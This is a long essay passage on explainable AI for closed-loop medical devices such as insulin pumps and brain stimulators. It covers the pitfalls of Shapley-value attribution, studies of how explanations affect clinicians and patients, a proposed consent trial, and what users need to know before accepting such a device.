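A small example shows how an accurate model can have insulin backwards, and how an explanation can hide this. Let *U* be the number of units by which a woman's insulin exceeds her average, and *C* the number of grams by which her carbohydrate does. She always takes one unit per 10 grams, so *C* = 10*U* throughout her records. Consider two rules for how far her glucose will be above its average:

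- Rule A is 5*U*.
- Rule B is 4*C* − 35*U*.

Substituting *C* = 10*U* into rule B gives 40*U* − 35*U* = 5*U*, so the rules agree on every record she has, though they disagree when she takes insulin without food.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for *U* = 5, *C* = 50 | +25 | +25 |
| Forecast for 2 extra units, no extra food | +10 | −70 |
| Marginal Shapley values for *U* = 5, *C* = 50 | Insulin +25, carbohydrate 0 | Insulin −175, carbohydrate +200 |
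| Conditional Shapley values for the same meal | +12.5 each | +12.5 each |

Marginal Shapley values replace an absent input with its average, regardless of the other input's value. Under rule B, insulin alone gives −35 × 5 = −175, and adding the carbohydrate contributes 200. These values show that the two rules work differently.

Conditional Shapley values replace an absent input with its expected value given the other input. If insulin is 5 units above average, carbohydrate must be 50 grams above, so both rules give +25 from either input alone. The first input added is therefore assigned the full 25 and the second 0, and averaging over the two orders gives 12.5 each. A patient would see the same explanation for both rules, even though after a correction dose (insulin taken without food to bring down high glucose) one lowers the forecast by 70 and the other raises it by 10.

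*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends marginal values for people who want to know why a model made a prediction, and conditional values for scientists looking for relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that marginal values can identify which of two correlated inputs a model uses, while conditional values split the credit between them.

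The drawback of marginal values is that they require running the model on combinations that never occurred. In this example, the calculation uses 5 extra units of insulin with an average amount of carbohydrate. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model must then extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. Unlike a formula, which extrapolates predictably, a network may produce almost anything there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both approaches have serious problems, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a continuing disagreement about which to prefer.

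For an insulin pump, the case for marginal values seems stronger. Insulin without food is unusual in these records, but it is a normal correction dose. The model has to handle it correctly, and developers need to know if its output there is strange.

Prendin and colleagues define SHAP in its conditional form. But their formula for a linear model multiplies an input's weight by the input's difference from its average, which is correct for correlated inputs only in the marginal form. Their software probably computed marginal values, because conditional values for two networks with such similar forecasts would have been much more alike.

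### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose an app using rule A tells the woman that insulin contributed +25 mg/dL to her forecast. This explanation is faithful to rule A, although the rule is wrong about her body. She can also use the score to predict how the forecast would change if she took more insulin, because rule A is linear and dividing 25 by her 5 units gives 5 mg/dL per unit. She generally couldn't do this if the app used a neural network.

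Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.

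The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of the input outside the small range the reader is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks can do this.

Suppose a reader wants to use a score to tell models in which more insulin raises the forecast from models in which it lowers the forecast. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of a correct answer for any model of the first kind, and specificity the lowest chance for any model of the other kind. Then, however the reader interprets the score,

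$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a 50% chance of being right about either kind, so no way of reading the score is guaranteed to do better.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one input, the insulin dose. Its Shapley value is the glucose forecast at the person's dose minus the average forecast over the baseline. Suppose half the baseline doses are 0 units, with a forecast of 140, and half are 10 units, with a forecast of 120, so the average is 130. If the person took 5 units and the forecast is 150, the Shapley value is +20. The calculation doesn't use the forecasts for 4 or 6 units, so the value would be +20 whether the forecast was 160 at 4 units and 140 at 6, or the reverse.

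A positive score therefore doesn't mean that more of the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Under the linear formula that Prendin and colleagues give, any input at its average scores zero, even if the model responds strongly to it. Yet they found scores of zero for insulin and carbohydrate at night and concluded that the forecast relied only on glucose. A user who saw "insulin: 0" at 3 a.m. might wrongly think that 2 extra units would not change the forecast.

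Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten networks on each, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effect with what they would expect from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, simpler methods that measure the effect of small changes, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. None of the datasets contained glucose or brain signals.

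This is consistent with what Prendin and colleagues found. The theorem concerns interpreting the scores for a single case with no other knowledge of the model. Prendin and colleagues had scores from six weeks of records, about 12,000 moments five minutes apart, and could see how the scores changed as insulin increased. They also knew what insulin should do. A pump user looking at last night's dose has only one set of scores.

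Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly with altered inputs instead. Testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs together could take about 20,000 runs, under their assumptions about how sharply its output can change. But an app would need only one more run to find out what the model would forecast after 2 extra units.

Explanations may also change when a manufacturer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining can reverse their order of importance up to half the time. A pump's app might start listing "latest reading" above "recent trend" after an update that hardly changed the doses. Averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models makes the order much more stable, but the average describes the group of models rather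 than the one in the pump.

### Why signals are hard to attribute

In a continuous signal, many inputs carry nearly the same information. Annuzzi and colleagues, for example, forecast glucose after meals for users of a closed-loop pump. Their network received the readings from the half hour before the meal and eight statistics calculated from them, including the mean, median, minimum and maximum. If glucose was steady at 150, several of these inputs would be about 150, and an explanation could attribute most of the forecast to any of them. A user who was told that the median was important could not act on that information.

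Delay causes another problem. Once insulin has begun to lower glucose, a network can detect its effect from the falling readings. A faithful explanation would then credit the readings, even though the insulin caused the fall. Recent glucose was the most important input in all four networks Prendin and colleagues trained (two designs, each at two forecast times).

The information in brain signals is often in a rhythm rather than in individual samples. A beta rhythm of 20 cycles per second goes from peak to trough in 25 milliseconds. If the recording started 25 milliseconds later, the peaks would fall where the troughs had been, but the strength of the rhythm, called beta power, would be about the same. A map that scores each sample would mark particular peaks and troughs, even though the model may depend only on beta power.

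Removing part of a signal, like removing part of a scan, can mislead a model. If a researcher sets a tenth of a second of the recording to zero, the signal jumps at each end of the gap. Sudden jumps contain a wide range of frequencies, including beta, so the model may respond to the jumps rather than to the missing data.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a model may rely on an electrode for reasons unrelated to the brain area beneath it. Suppose one electrode picks up a signal for hand movement mixed with interference from eye blinks, and a second picks up only the blinks. A model can recover the movement signal by subtracting the second electrode's signal from the first's. A faithful explanation would give the second electrode a large score, even though the brain area beneath it may have nothing to do with the movement.

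Researchers can test attribution methods on artificial EEG because they know which signal they planted in it. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal tested twelve methods this way in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG using simulated ground truth* (2023). The basic saliency method, which is the most used for EEG, failed the test with random weights. DeepLift was consistently accurate about the planted signal's time, location and frequency. But it had done poorly on Jin and colleagues' artificial brain tumours, so a method that works on signals may not work on scans. Planted signals are also simpler than the patterns a network finds in a real patient's recording.

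### Explanations in brain devices

Few developers of AI-based brain devices use explanation methods. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, reviewed 161 studies of closed-loop systems for neurological and psychiatric conditions, published from 2010 to January 2025. Only 14, or about 9%, used such methods. Six of the 14 ranked inputs by importance, and four used SHAP.

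The other 91% of systems were not all opaque. The review left out devices that follow simple thresholds, but it included many studies that used linear models, which need no separate explanation. Also, not all 14 studies explained what a device did to a patient. One ranked facts such as age and body mass index as predictors of complications from brain stimulation surgery, and another used Shapley values to choose inputs for predicting the severity of tinnitus.

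Schopp and colleagues think limited hardware is one reason explanations are rare. Four of the studies they reviewed mentioned the need to process signals in real time, and five described limits on an implant's memory, battery or computing power. However, these concerns were about running the models, not about any measured increase in the time or computing resources needed to explain them.

Explanations can require a lot of computation. For their tables, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP values from 100 reference cases and 500 combinations of inputs, which implies about 50,000 runs of the model per explanation. An implant could not complete that many runs between changes of current, but it could store the signal from before an unusual change for a computer at the clinic to analyse later. Storing signals uses memory, and sending them to a company's servers, an approach favoured in some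 of the studies for heavy computation, would create new privacy risks for a person's brain recordings.

Schopp and colleagues also describe the brain itself as poorly understood, a problem that a better battery would not solve. Prendin and colleagues could recognise a faulty network because insulin is known to lower glucose. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how most brain signals relate to depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. If SHAP showed that a stimulator for depression increased its current when a certain rhythm weakened, a developer might not be able to tell whether the model had found a real sign of illness or a coincidence in a few patients' data. SHAP's success with glucose may therefore not carry over to many brain devices.

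### Developers and patients

Developers and researchers are the main users of these explanations. Rajpura and colleagues found that the most common purpose in 84 studies of brain-computer interfaces was to check that a model had learned features that made sense to neuroscientists, followed by improving and debugging the model. A developer can compare thousands of explanations, run the model on altered inputs, and retrain it if something is wrong. (What clinicians want from an explanation is a separate matter.)

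A patient can do much less with the same output. Prendin and colleagues describe a dinner with about 90 grams of carbohydrate and more than 5 units of insulin. For the filtered network, SHAP assigned +0.76 to carbohydrate, −0.27 to insulin and −0.1 to the current glucose reading. An experienced pump user would see that the signs were right, and would be alarmed if insulin had a plus sign. But she couldn't work out from −0.27 what one more unit would do. If the app showed only "main factors: meal, insulin", she wouldn't see the signs either.

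A patient could learn more from an app that, as Babic and colleagues suggest, lets her change an input and see the new forecast. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes a model that allows this for carbohydrate, exercise, insulin dose, and the time between insulin and a meal. It also reports which fixed facts about a person influenced the model's forecasts. Income was among the most important, ahead of race and sex. A patient might well want to know that before accepting a pump that used such a model.

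These what-if forecasts show what the model would predict, which may not be what her body would do. With the plain network, the app would show 2 extra units raising her glucose, and she might take the result more seriously because she ran the test herself. *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor-Based Comparative Framework* (2026) cautions against treating a model's responses to altered glucose readings as validated physiological effects.

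A developer should therefore check the model's responses before giving patients such a tool, and a clinician could tell the patient the result before she accepts the device. If extra insulin raised the glucose forecast in 15% of tests, as it did with the best network in Zhang and colleagues' study, the patient would have good reason not to let the model set her doses unless fixed limits kept those errors from harming her.

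## Whether explanations improve people's understanding and decisions

Even an accurate explanation can support consent only if the person who reads it learns something. Experiments on this measure at least four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Trust is how willing people are to rely on the system.
- Satisfaction is how much they like the explanation, or feel that it told them enough.
- Measured understanding is how well they answer questions about the system, such as whether a pump will cut insulin after a run.
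- Appropriate reliance is accepting the system's good outputs and rejecting its bad ones.

Measured understanding is the relevant test of whether explanations support consent. A patient may trust her pump more after reading an explanation, but if she still can't say what it will do when she skips dinner, she is no better able to decide whether to accept it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, notes that explanations raise trust only in some contexts. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that an earlier review found confusing explanations can lower clinicians' trust.

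Appropriate reliance is harder to measure than it looks. Someone who starts overruling more of a system's errors may just be overruling everything more often. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The measure *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) shows how well a person tells a model's wrong outputs from its right ones. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrules, *F* is the share of right outputs that she overrules, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists agree with the model more often. Calculated from the average rates, *d′* was 0.94 with the maps and 0.79 without, so the maps may also have made the radiologists slightly better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

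### Clinicians given a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each to be a cause. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations.

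Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from there.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but probably not enough to cancel the harm from the biased models.

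According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the models, so inaccurate explanations don't seem to have been the problem. Perhaps they thought a highlighted patch of bone was a detail they had overlooked.

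### Later experiments with clinicians

The clearest positive result is for explanations written by a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

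Some of that gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. That difference could have added up to 5 percentage points to the accuracy of a radiologist who followed the advice. The step-by-step group was still ahead after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect.

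The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list of possible diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time.

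The experiment closest to a closed-loop device used a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation based on Shapley values. The doctors' average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89, when explanations were added, was not statistically significant, and practice with the cases may also have contributed to it because every doctor saw the explanations last. The doctors' confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

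He and colleagues had adjusted these explanations to agree with medical knowledge. They constrained how the scores were calculated, and specialists reviewed the results until they made medical sense. In one case, a patient's glucose after lunch rose when his insulin before lunch was cut. According to the original explanation, this had lowered the model's next dose, but according to the adjusted one, it had raised the dose. The adjusted explanation is more plausible, but the model's dose was the same either way, so adjustments like this could hide a mistake in the model.

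In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with scrambled ones without telling the doctors. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. The change affected junior doctors most. The doctors were evidently reading the explanations, and bad ones could do harm, but some of the drop may have been a sensible loss of confidence.

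Other results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, wrong predictions lowered users' confidence more when they came with an explanation, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed a dataset in which dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Combining independent judgements from the dermatologists and the AI raised accuracy by 3 points.

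*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or familiar concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. Ud Din and colleagues consider much of this research fragile. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the insulin study would fall into that group.

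Some studies can't detect misplaced trust. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts judged explanations of five predictions about Alzheimer's disease and endorsed both the prediction and its rationale in 71% of their responses. But all five predictions were correct, so the study can't show whether the experts would have rejected a wrong one.

### When explanations help

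An explanation is most likely to help if it gives readers useful information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged written texts with an AI's help. In the experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy. People are poor at this on their own, and were right only 51.1% of the time on the hotel reviews included in *Beyond AI advice*. In the experiment on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little that people couldn't see for themselves, and hardly helped.

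By that standard, telling a pump user that her dose rose because her glucose was rising adds little, since she can see the glucose curve. She might learn more if told that the pump had limited her dose because insulin from dinner was still active.

Explanations don't seem to help people when an AI is wrong, which is when they need the help most. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles after seeing an AI's answer, then could change their own answers after seeing its explanation. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right.

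Explanations written to persuade may worsen people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade. This is a concern because a manufacturer has an interest in making its pump's explanations reassuring.

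Even when a model is interpretable, seeing how it works can make its errors harder to notice. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple formula with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see a model's formula, whether simple or not, were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A patient might therefore understand a pump's rule better and still be slower to notice a failed sensor.

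### What patients want to know

Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, asked 1,000 South Koreans to imagine that a doctor had recommended a biopsy or surgery to check for cancer, after either a radiologist or an AI tool had read a scan. Participants rated how important various facts would be to their decision, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings when an AI tool had read a scan for possible thyroid cancer.

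| Information | Importance |
|---|---|
| Side effects of the procedure | 6.19 |
| Whether the doctor and the AI agreed | 5.92 |
| The doctor's experience with the tool | 5.89 |
| The tool's performance | 5.87 |
| Why the doctor followed or rejected its advice, if they disagreed | 5.77 |
| Whether the doctor used AI at all | 5.66 |
| The AI's architecture and training | 5.59 |
| Whether a diagnosis without AI was possible | 5.55 |

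People rated the use of AI about as important as the procedure's short-term effects on their quality of life, which doctors routinely disclose. They rated the AI's performance as more important than its architecture, which fits the view that consent needs evidence of outcomes. But the ratings for the seven facts about AI differ by less than half a point, and survey respondents give up nothing by calling something important. Park also didn't ask about explanations of individual outputs. The closest question was about the doctor's reasons for following or rejecting the AI, and nobody gives such reasons when a pump sets a dose.

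The low rating for opting out may also not apply to closed-loop devices. These respondents were considering a scan that someone had already read, whereas a person with an implanted stimulator may live with its decisions for years.

### Feeling informed

Many experiments with lay people measure only how well participants think they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw visual explanations of an AI's decisions with and without an added explanation from a language model. The added explanation raised both their self-rated understanding and their trust. Nearly all of the gain in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points) was statistically linked to the gain in self-rated understanding. If people only feel that they understand better, they may trust a system without good reason.

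People can badly overestimate how well they understand something. They tend to think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave SHAP explanations to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers tested them on it.

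An explanation can also raise trust without containing any information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier to copy five pages. About 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told the person had to make copies. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested this with a software prototype that gave nutrition advice. People who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as people who got real ones. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

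In the photocopier experiment, the empty reason no longer increased agreement when the request was for 20 pages. People agreed 24% of the time with or without it, compared with 42% when the person asking said they were in a rush. Patients deciding whether to accept an implant may likewise pay more attention to what an explanation says than people trying out a nutrition app do.

Some explanations improve measured understanding. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues tested 199 people on their understanding of an algorithm for university admissions. Explanations that showed its inner workings raised participants' scores, and so did letting them change an applicant's details and see the result. The interactive version worked better but took longer. Neither affected participants' trust in the algorithm.

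### How well patients understand ordinary consent

Patients often sign consent forms without understanding them well. In 2015, Tam and colleagues pooled three decades of studies and found that about three-quarters of clinical trial participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment was assigned at random. In 2009, Falagas and colleagues reviewed studies of surgical patients and found adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies.

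Poor understanding is partly due to the consent forms. Rhu and Choi, who studied forms for liver surgery at seven Korean hospitals, note that complex language can limit comprehension. Menon, Omar and colleagues write in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that American doctors are supposed to use language a middle-school pupil could follow.

A fairer test of explanations of a pump is therefore whether patients understand more than they would after an ordinary consent discussion of the same length. It would be unfair to reject the explanations just because some patients still misunderstand the pump afterwards. Better consent methods can raise that baseline. A 2020 review by Glaser and colleagues of attempts to improve consent found the most consistent gains when clinicians asked patients to repeat the information in their own words, or when patients used interactive digital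 tools.

Patients who understand a procedure better aren't always more satisfied with the consent process. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomized trial in which patients learned about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either from a doctor or by questioning GPT-3. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have detected the difference.

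Menon and colleagues argue that explaining an AI system to the people it affects can have value in itself, because doing so recognises their dignity. This could justify giving patients an honest explanation even if their test scores didn't improve, but not an empty or misleading one, because giving them that would treat them as people to be managed.

### A trial with pump users

None of these experiments tested patients who use closed-loop devices. The study of insulin dosing involved only doctors, who had time to consider each dose, and most of the experiments with lay people did not concern their health. No published trial appears to have tested whether explaining the actions of a pump or stimulator helps its wearer understand the device.

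A suitable trial would recruit adults with type 1 diabetes who are deciding whether to accept a pump with an opaque dosing model. Everyone would get the usual consent discussion and the pump's trial results, and then, for the same length of time, one of four things chosen at random:

1. More discussion of the trial results.
2. Explanations of doses from other users' records, by a method that had passed tests of faithfulness on this model.
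3. Empty explanations of the same length, such as "The pump changed the dose because its model calculated that a change was needed."
4. Practice with a simulator that shows how the pump responds to meals, exercise and illness.

The empty explanations would show whether any benefit came from the content of the real ones or just from having something to read. The simulator would show whether patients learn more by watching what the pump does. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the third group that their explanations had been empty and offer them real information before they made a final decision.

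Before deciding, each person would predict what the pump would do in 20 situations she hadn't seen, such as a missed meal or a night with a fever. She would also answer questions about the main risks, the alternatives and how to take over if a sensor failed. She would rate her confidence in each answer so that the researchers could tell whether her confidence had risen faster than her score.

The trial would also need planted errors, in a simulator rather than a working pump. Each person could review 40 simulated doses and decide whether to accept each one or suspend the pump. The two groups that had explanations before would have them here too. Ten of the doses would be wrong, perhaps because a sensor had slipped or the model had treated insulin as raising glucose. Some of the correct doses would come with a false explanation. Comparing the groups' *d′* (their ability to tell wrong doses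 from correct ones) would show whether explanations helped people spot the errors or only changed how often they intervened.

Researchers would repeat the tests after three months and a year, and after any major software update. They would also record how often people switched off the automatic dosing, whether they stopped using the pump, and whether they would make the same choice again. A patient who understood the pump when she accepted it but forgot most of what she knew within months would need another conversation about it.

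The number of people needed depends on the outcome. If test scores have a standard deviation *σ* of 20 percentage points, and the smallest difference worth detecting, *δ*, is 10 points, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 400}{100} \approx 63$$

people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With four groups and some dropouts, about 300 people would be enough. Harm is much rarer. If 5% of users had a severe low each year and better understanding halved that, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

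## What users need in order to consent to a closed-loop device

A user's pump can compute 288 doses in a day, including while she sleeps. Considering each one for a minute would take her almost five hours, so she accepts or refuses the pump's control policy rather than each dose.

She can agree to a policy without following its computation, but she needs to know what she is permitting. Six things seem essential, and Tandem's Control-IQ pump can illustrate them. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, interviewed 22 adults in Scotland who had used it for six to twelve months, and they describe its main rules. (Glucose figures here are in mg/dL, converted from theirs.)

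- Its aim. The normal target is about 113–160. Sleep mode narrows this to about 113–120, and exercise mode raises the lower end to about 140.
- Its range of actions. The pump can raise, lower or stop the background insulin, and it gives an extra correction dose if it forecasts glucose above 180.
- Its limits. It gives at most one automatic correction an hour, and none in sleep mode. Background insulin stops at 70.
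- Its typical failures. The pump can lose contact with the sensor, for example, or the user can forget to enter a meal.
- How to override it. The user can change the mode or take over the dosing, but she can't take back insulin that the pump has already delivered.
- Who may change it. The user and her clinic set the background rates and the carbohydrate ratios, and the manufacturer can revise the algorithm.

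If the manufacturer replaced Control-IQ's equations with an opaque neural network and kept the same targets and limits, most of this list would stay the same. The typical failures would be the hardest part to fill in, because engineers would have to find them by testing instead of working them out from the equations.

The looser the limits, the more she needs to know beyond this list. If they allow anything from no insulin to a dangerous amount, she needs good evidence of how the pump behaves within that range.

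### What clinicians ask about

Clinicians who work with brain devices seem to care more about what a device does than about how its model works. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 of them in Germany and Switzerland, mostly neurologists and neurosurgeons. Only three brought up formal explanation methods, such as rankings of inputs or counterfactuals, without being prompted. Eleven were most concerned with outputs, including whether they were safe and helped patients. Seven stressed fixed safety limits, for instance so that a change in stimulation couldn't endanger someone driving.

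Nine clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Nine welcomed charts of the training data, which could help them judge whether it included patients like their own. This fits the list above fairly well, but their interest in training data adds to it. A patient whose main problem is tremor has reason to ask whether the developers tested the device on people with tremor.

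One interviewee described a project in which a hormone level was important to an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised it as "complete nonsense", because the hormone level merely indicated that a patient was taking a drug given only to the very ill. Here, knowing which inputs mattered helped a clinician check a model under development.

The counts shouldn't be given too much weight, because interviewees who didn't mention a method unprompted had not necessarily rejected it. Schopp and colleagues report that clinicians did value importance scores that supported their own reasoning. Few devices of this kind are in routine use, so most of the interviewees had probably never needed to explain one to a patient.

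Some of the clinicians also spoke for patients. One said the AI and its training data were irrelevant "for 99,9% of all patients", though interesting to the clinician personally. Another said patients show little concern about how transparent an algorithm is. These impressions may be accurate, but patients tend to ask about what their doctor raises, and a doctor who thinks the algorithm is irrelevant is unlikely to raise it.

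*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite claim, that patients have a greater need for explanations because opacity seems to undermine their autonomy and consent. Its source is the article by Abgrall and colleagues on whether models should be explainable to clinicians, so neither claim is based on asking patients.

### What patients and caregivers say

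Hardly anyone mentioned automation when researchers asked about the decision to join a trial of adaptive brain stimulation. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 patients in such trials, 20 of their caregivers, and 10 people who had declined to take part. Of the 41 patients and caregivers, 27 said they hoped for relief from symptoms. Seven of the ten decliners gave practical reasons, such as the distance to the clinic or the number of follow-up visits. Five were uneasy about how new the technology was, including one whose daughter had said, "you will not be one of the first people".

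Outram and colleagues write that enthusiasm or concern about automatic adjustment was "notably absent" from these decisions. Some people were reassured that a clinician could switch off the adaptive part and leave them with conventional stimulation, which suggests that they cared more about having this option than about the algorithm.

The interviews do not show that automation does not matter to patients. The interviewers asked why people had joined or declined, not what they thought of a device that changes its own settings, and Outram and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the answers. It is also unclear how many interviewees understood that they could go back to conventional stimulation. Some may not have mentioned automation because nobody had explained it well.

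Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, asked 16 users of brain and nerve devices what information they had been missing. Fifteen thought the information they received beforehand was generally sufficient, but 11 named gaps, often wanting to know more about how likely the device was to fail, what would happen to their data, and how side effects such as weight change might affect them. Eleven also wanted to know about ties between their doctors, universities and device companies. Nine wanted to discuss long-term care before starting, including who would replace batteries and update software.

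One man with a spinal stimulator recalled hearing how the technology worked, but also "that it is not understood why it works". His case resembles that of patients who take drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. He first tried the stimulator with temporary leads, which gave him evidence about whether it had any effect on his own body.

Reasons for individual outputs were not among the main information gaps in the study. But only half of the participants had implants. The others had used technologies such as magnetic stimulation or MRI, which don't adjust a treatment by themselves. The study is better evidence that people want to know about failure rates and upkeep than that they don't want explanations.

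### Learning a pump by wearing it

People who use automated insulin systems seem to learn how they dose mostly by watching them work. In Burnside, Haitana and colleagues' *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* (2023), one adult was "obsessed with looking at my phone" for the first day or two, then decided that the system was doing a better job than they had. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes people who worried about giving up control to a system that didn't need them to enter meals. All the interviewees trusted it by the end of eight weeks, but they had volunteered for a trial, and their trust doesn't show that they understood the system.

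*Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, a study of young Control-IQ users, describes a clearer sign of understanding. One user checks a small diamond on the pump's screen before having a snack. Orange means the pump is reducing background insulin, and red means it has stopped background insulin because it predicts low glucose. If glucose starts to rise, the user enters the snack so that the pump will cover it with insulin. If the diamond turns red and glucose keeps falling, the user eats the snack without entering it. This functional understanding doesn't require scores for the inputs.

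Some users want to help the system once they trust it. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports interviews with 24 adults, adolescents and parents before they started on a closed-loop system and again three months later. Contrary to their expectations, most wanted to work with it, for example by telling it that their routine had changed or how hard they were exercising. To do this well, a user has to know what information the system already has. She could learn this more reliably from a fixed list of its inputs than by inferring them from explanations of past doses.

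The Māori participants used an open-source system, so anyone could read its code. Burnside and colleagues nevertheless recommend training on how the algorithm makes decisions, particularly where its behaviour tends to raise doubts. For example, the algorithm counts sugar eaten to treat low blood sugar when it recommends a later dose. Users who don't know this may think the recommendation is wrong. Publishing the code did not prevent this confusion, but one sentence of general explanation before they start using the system would.

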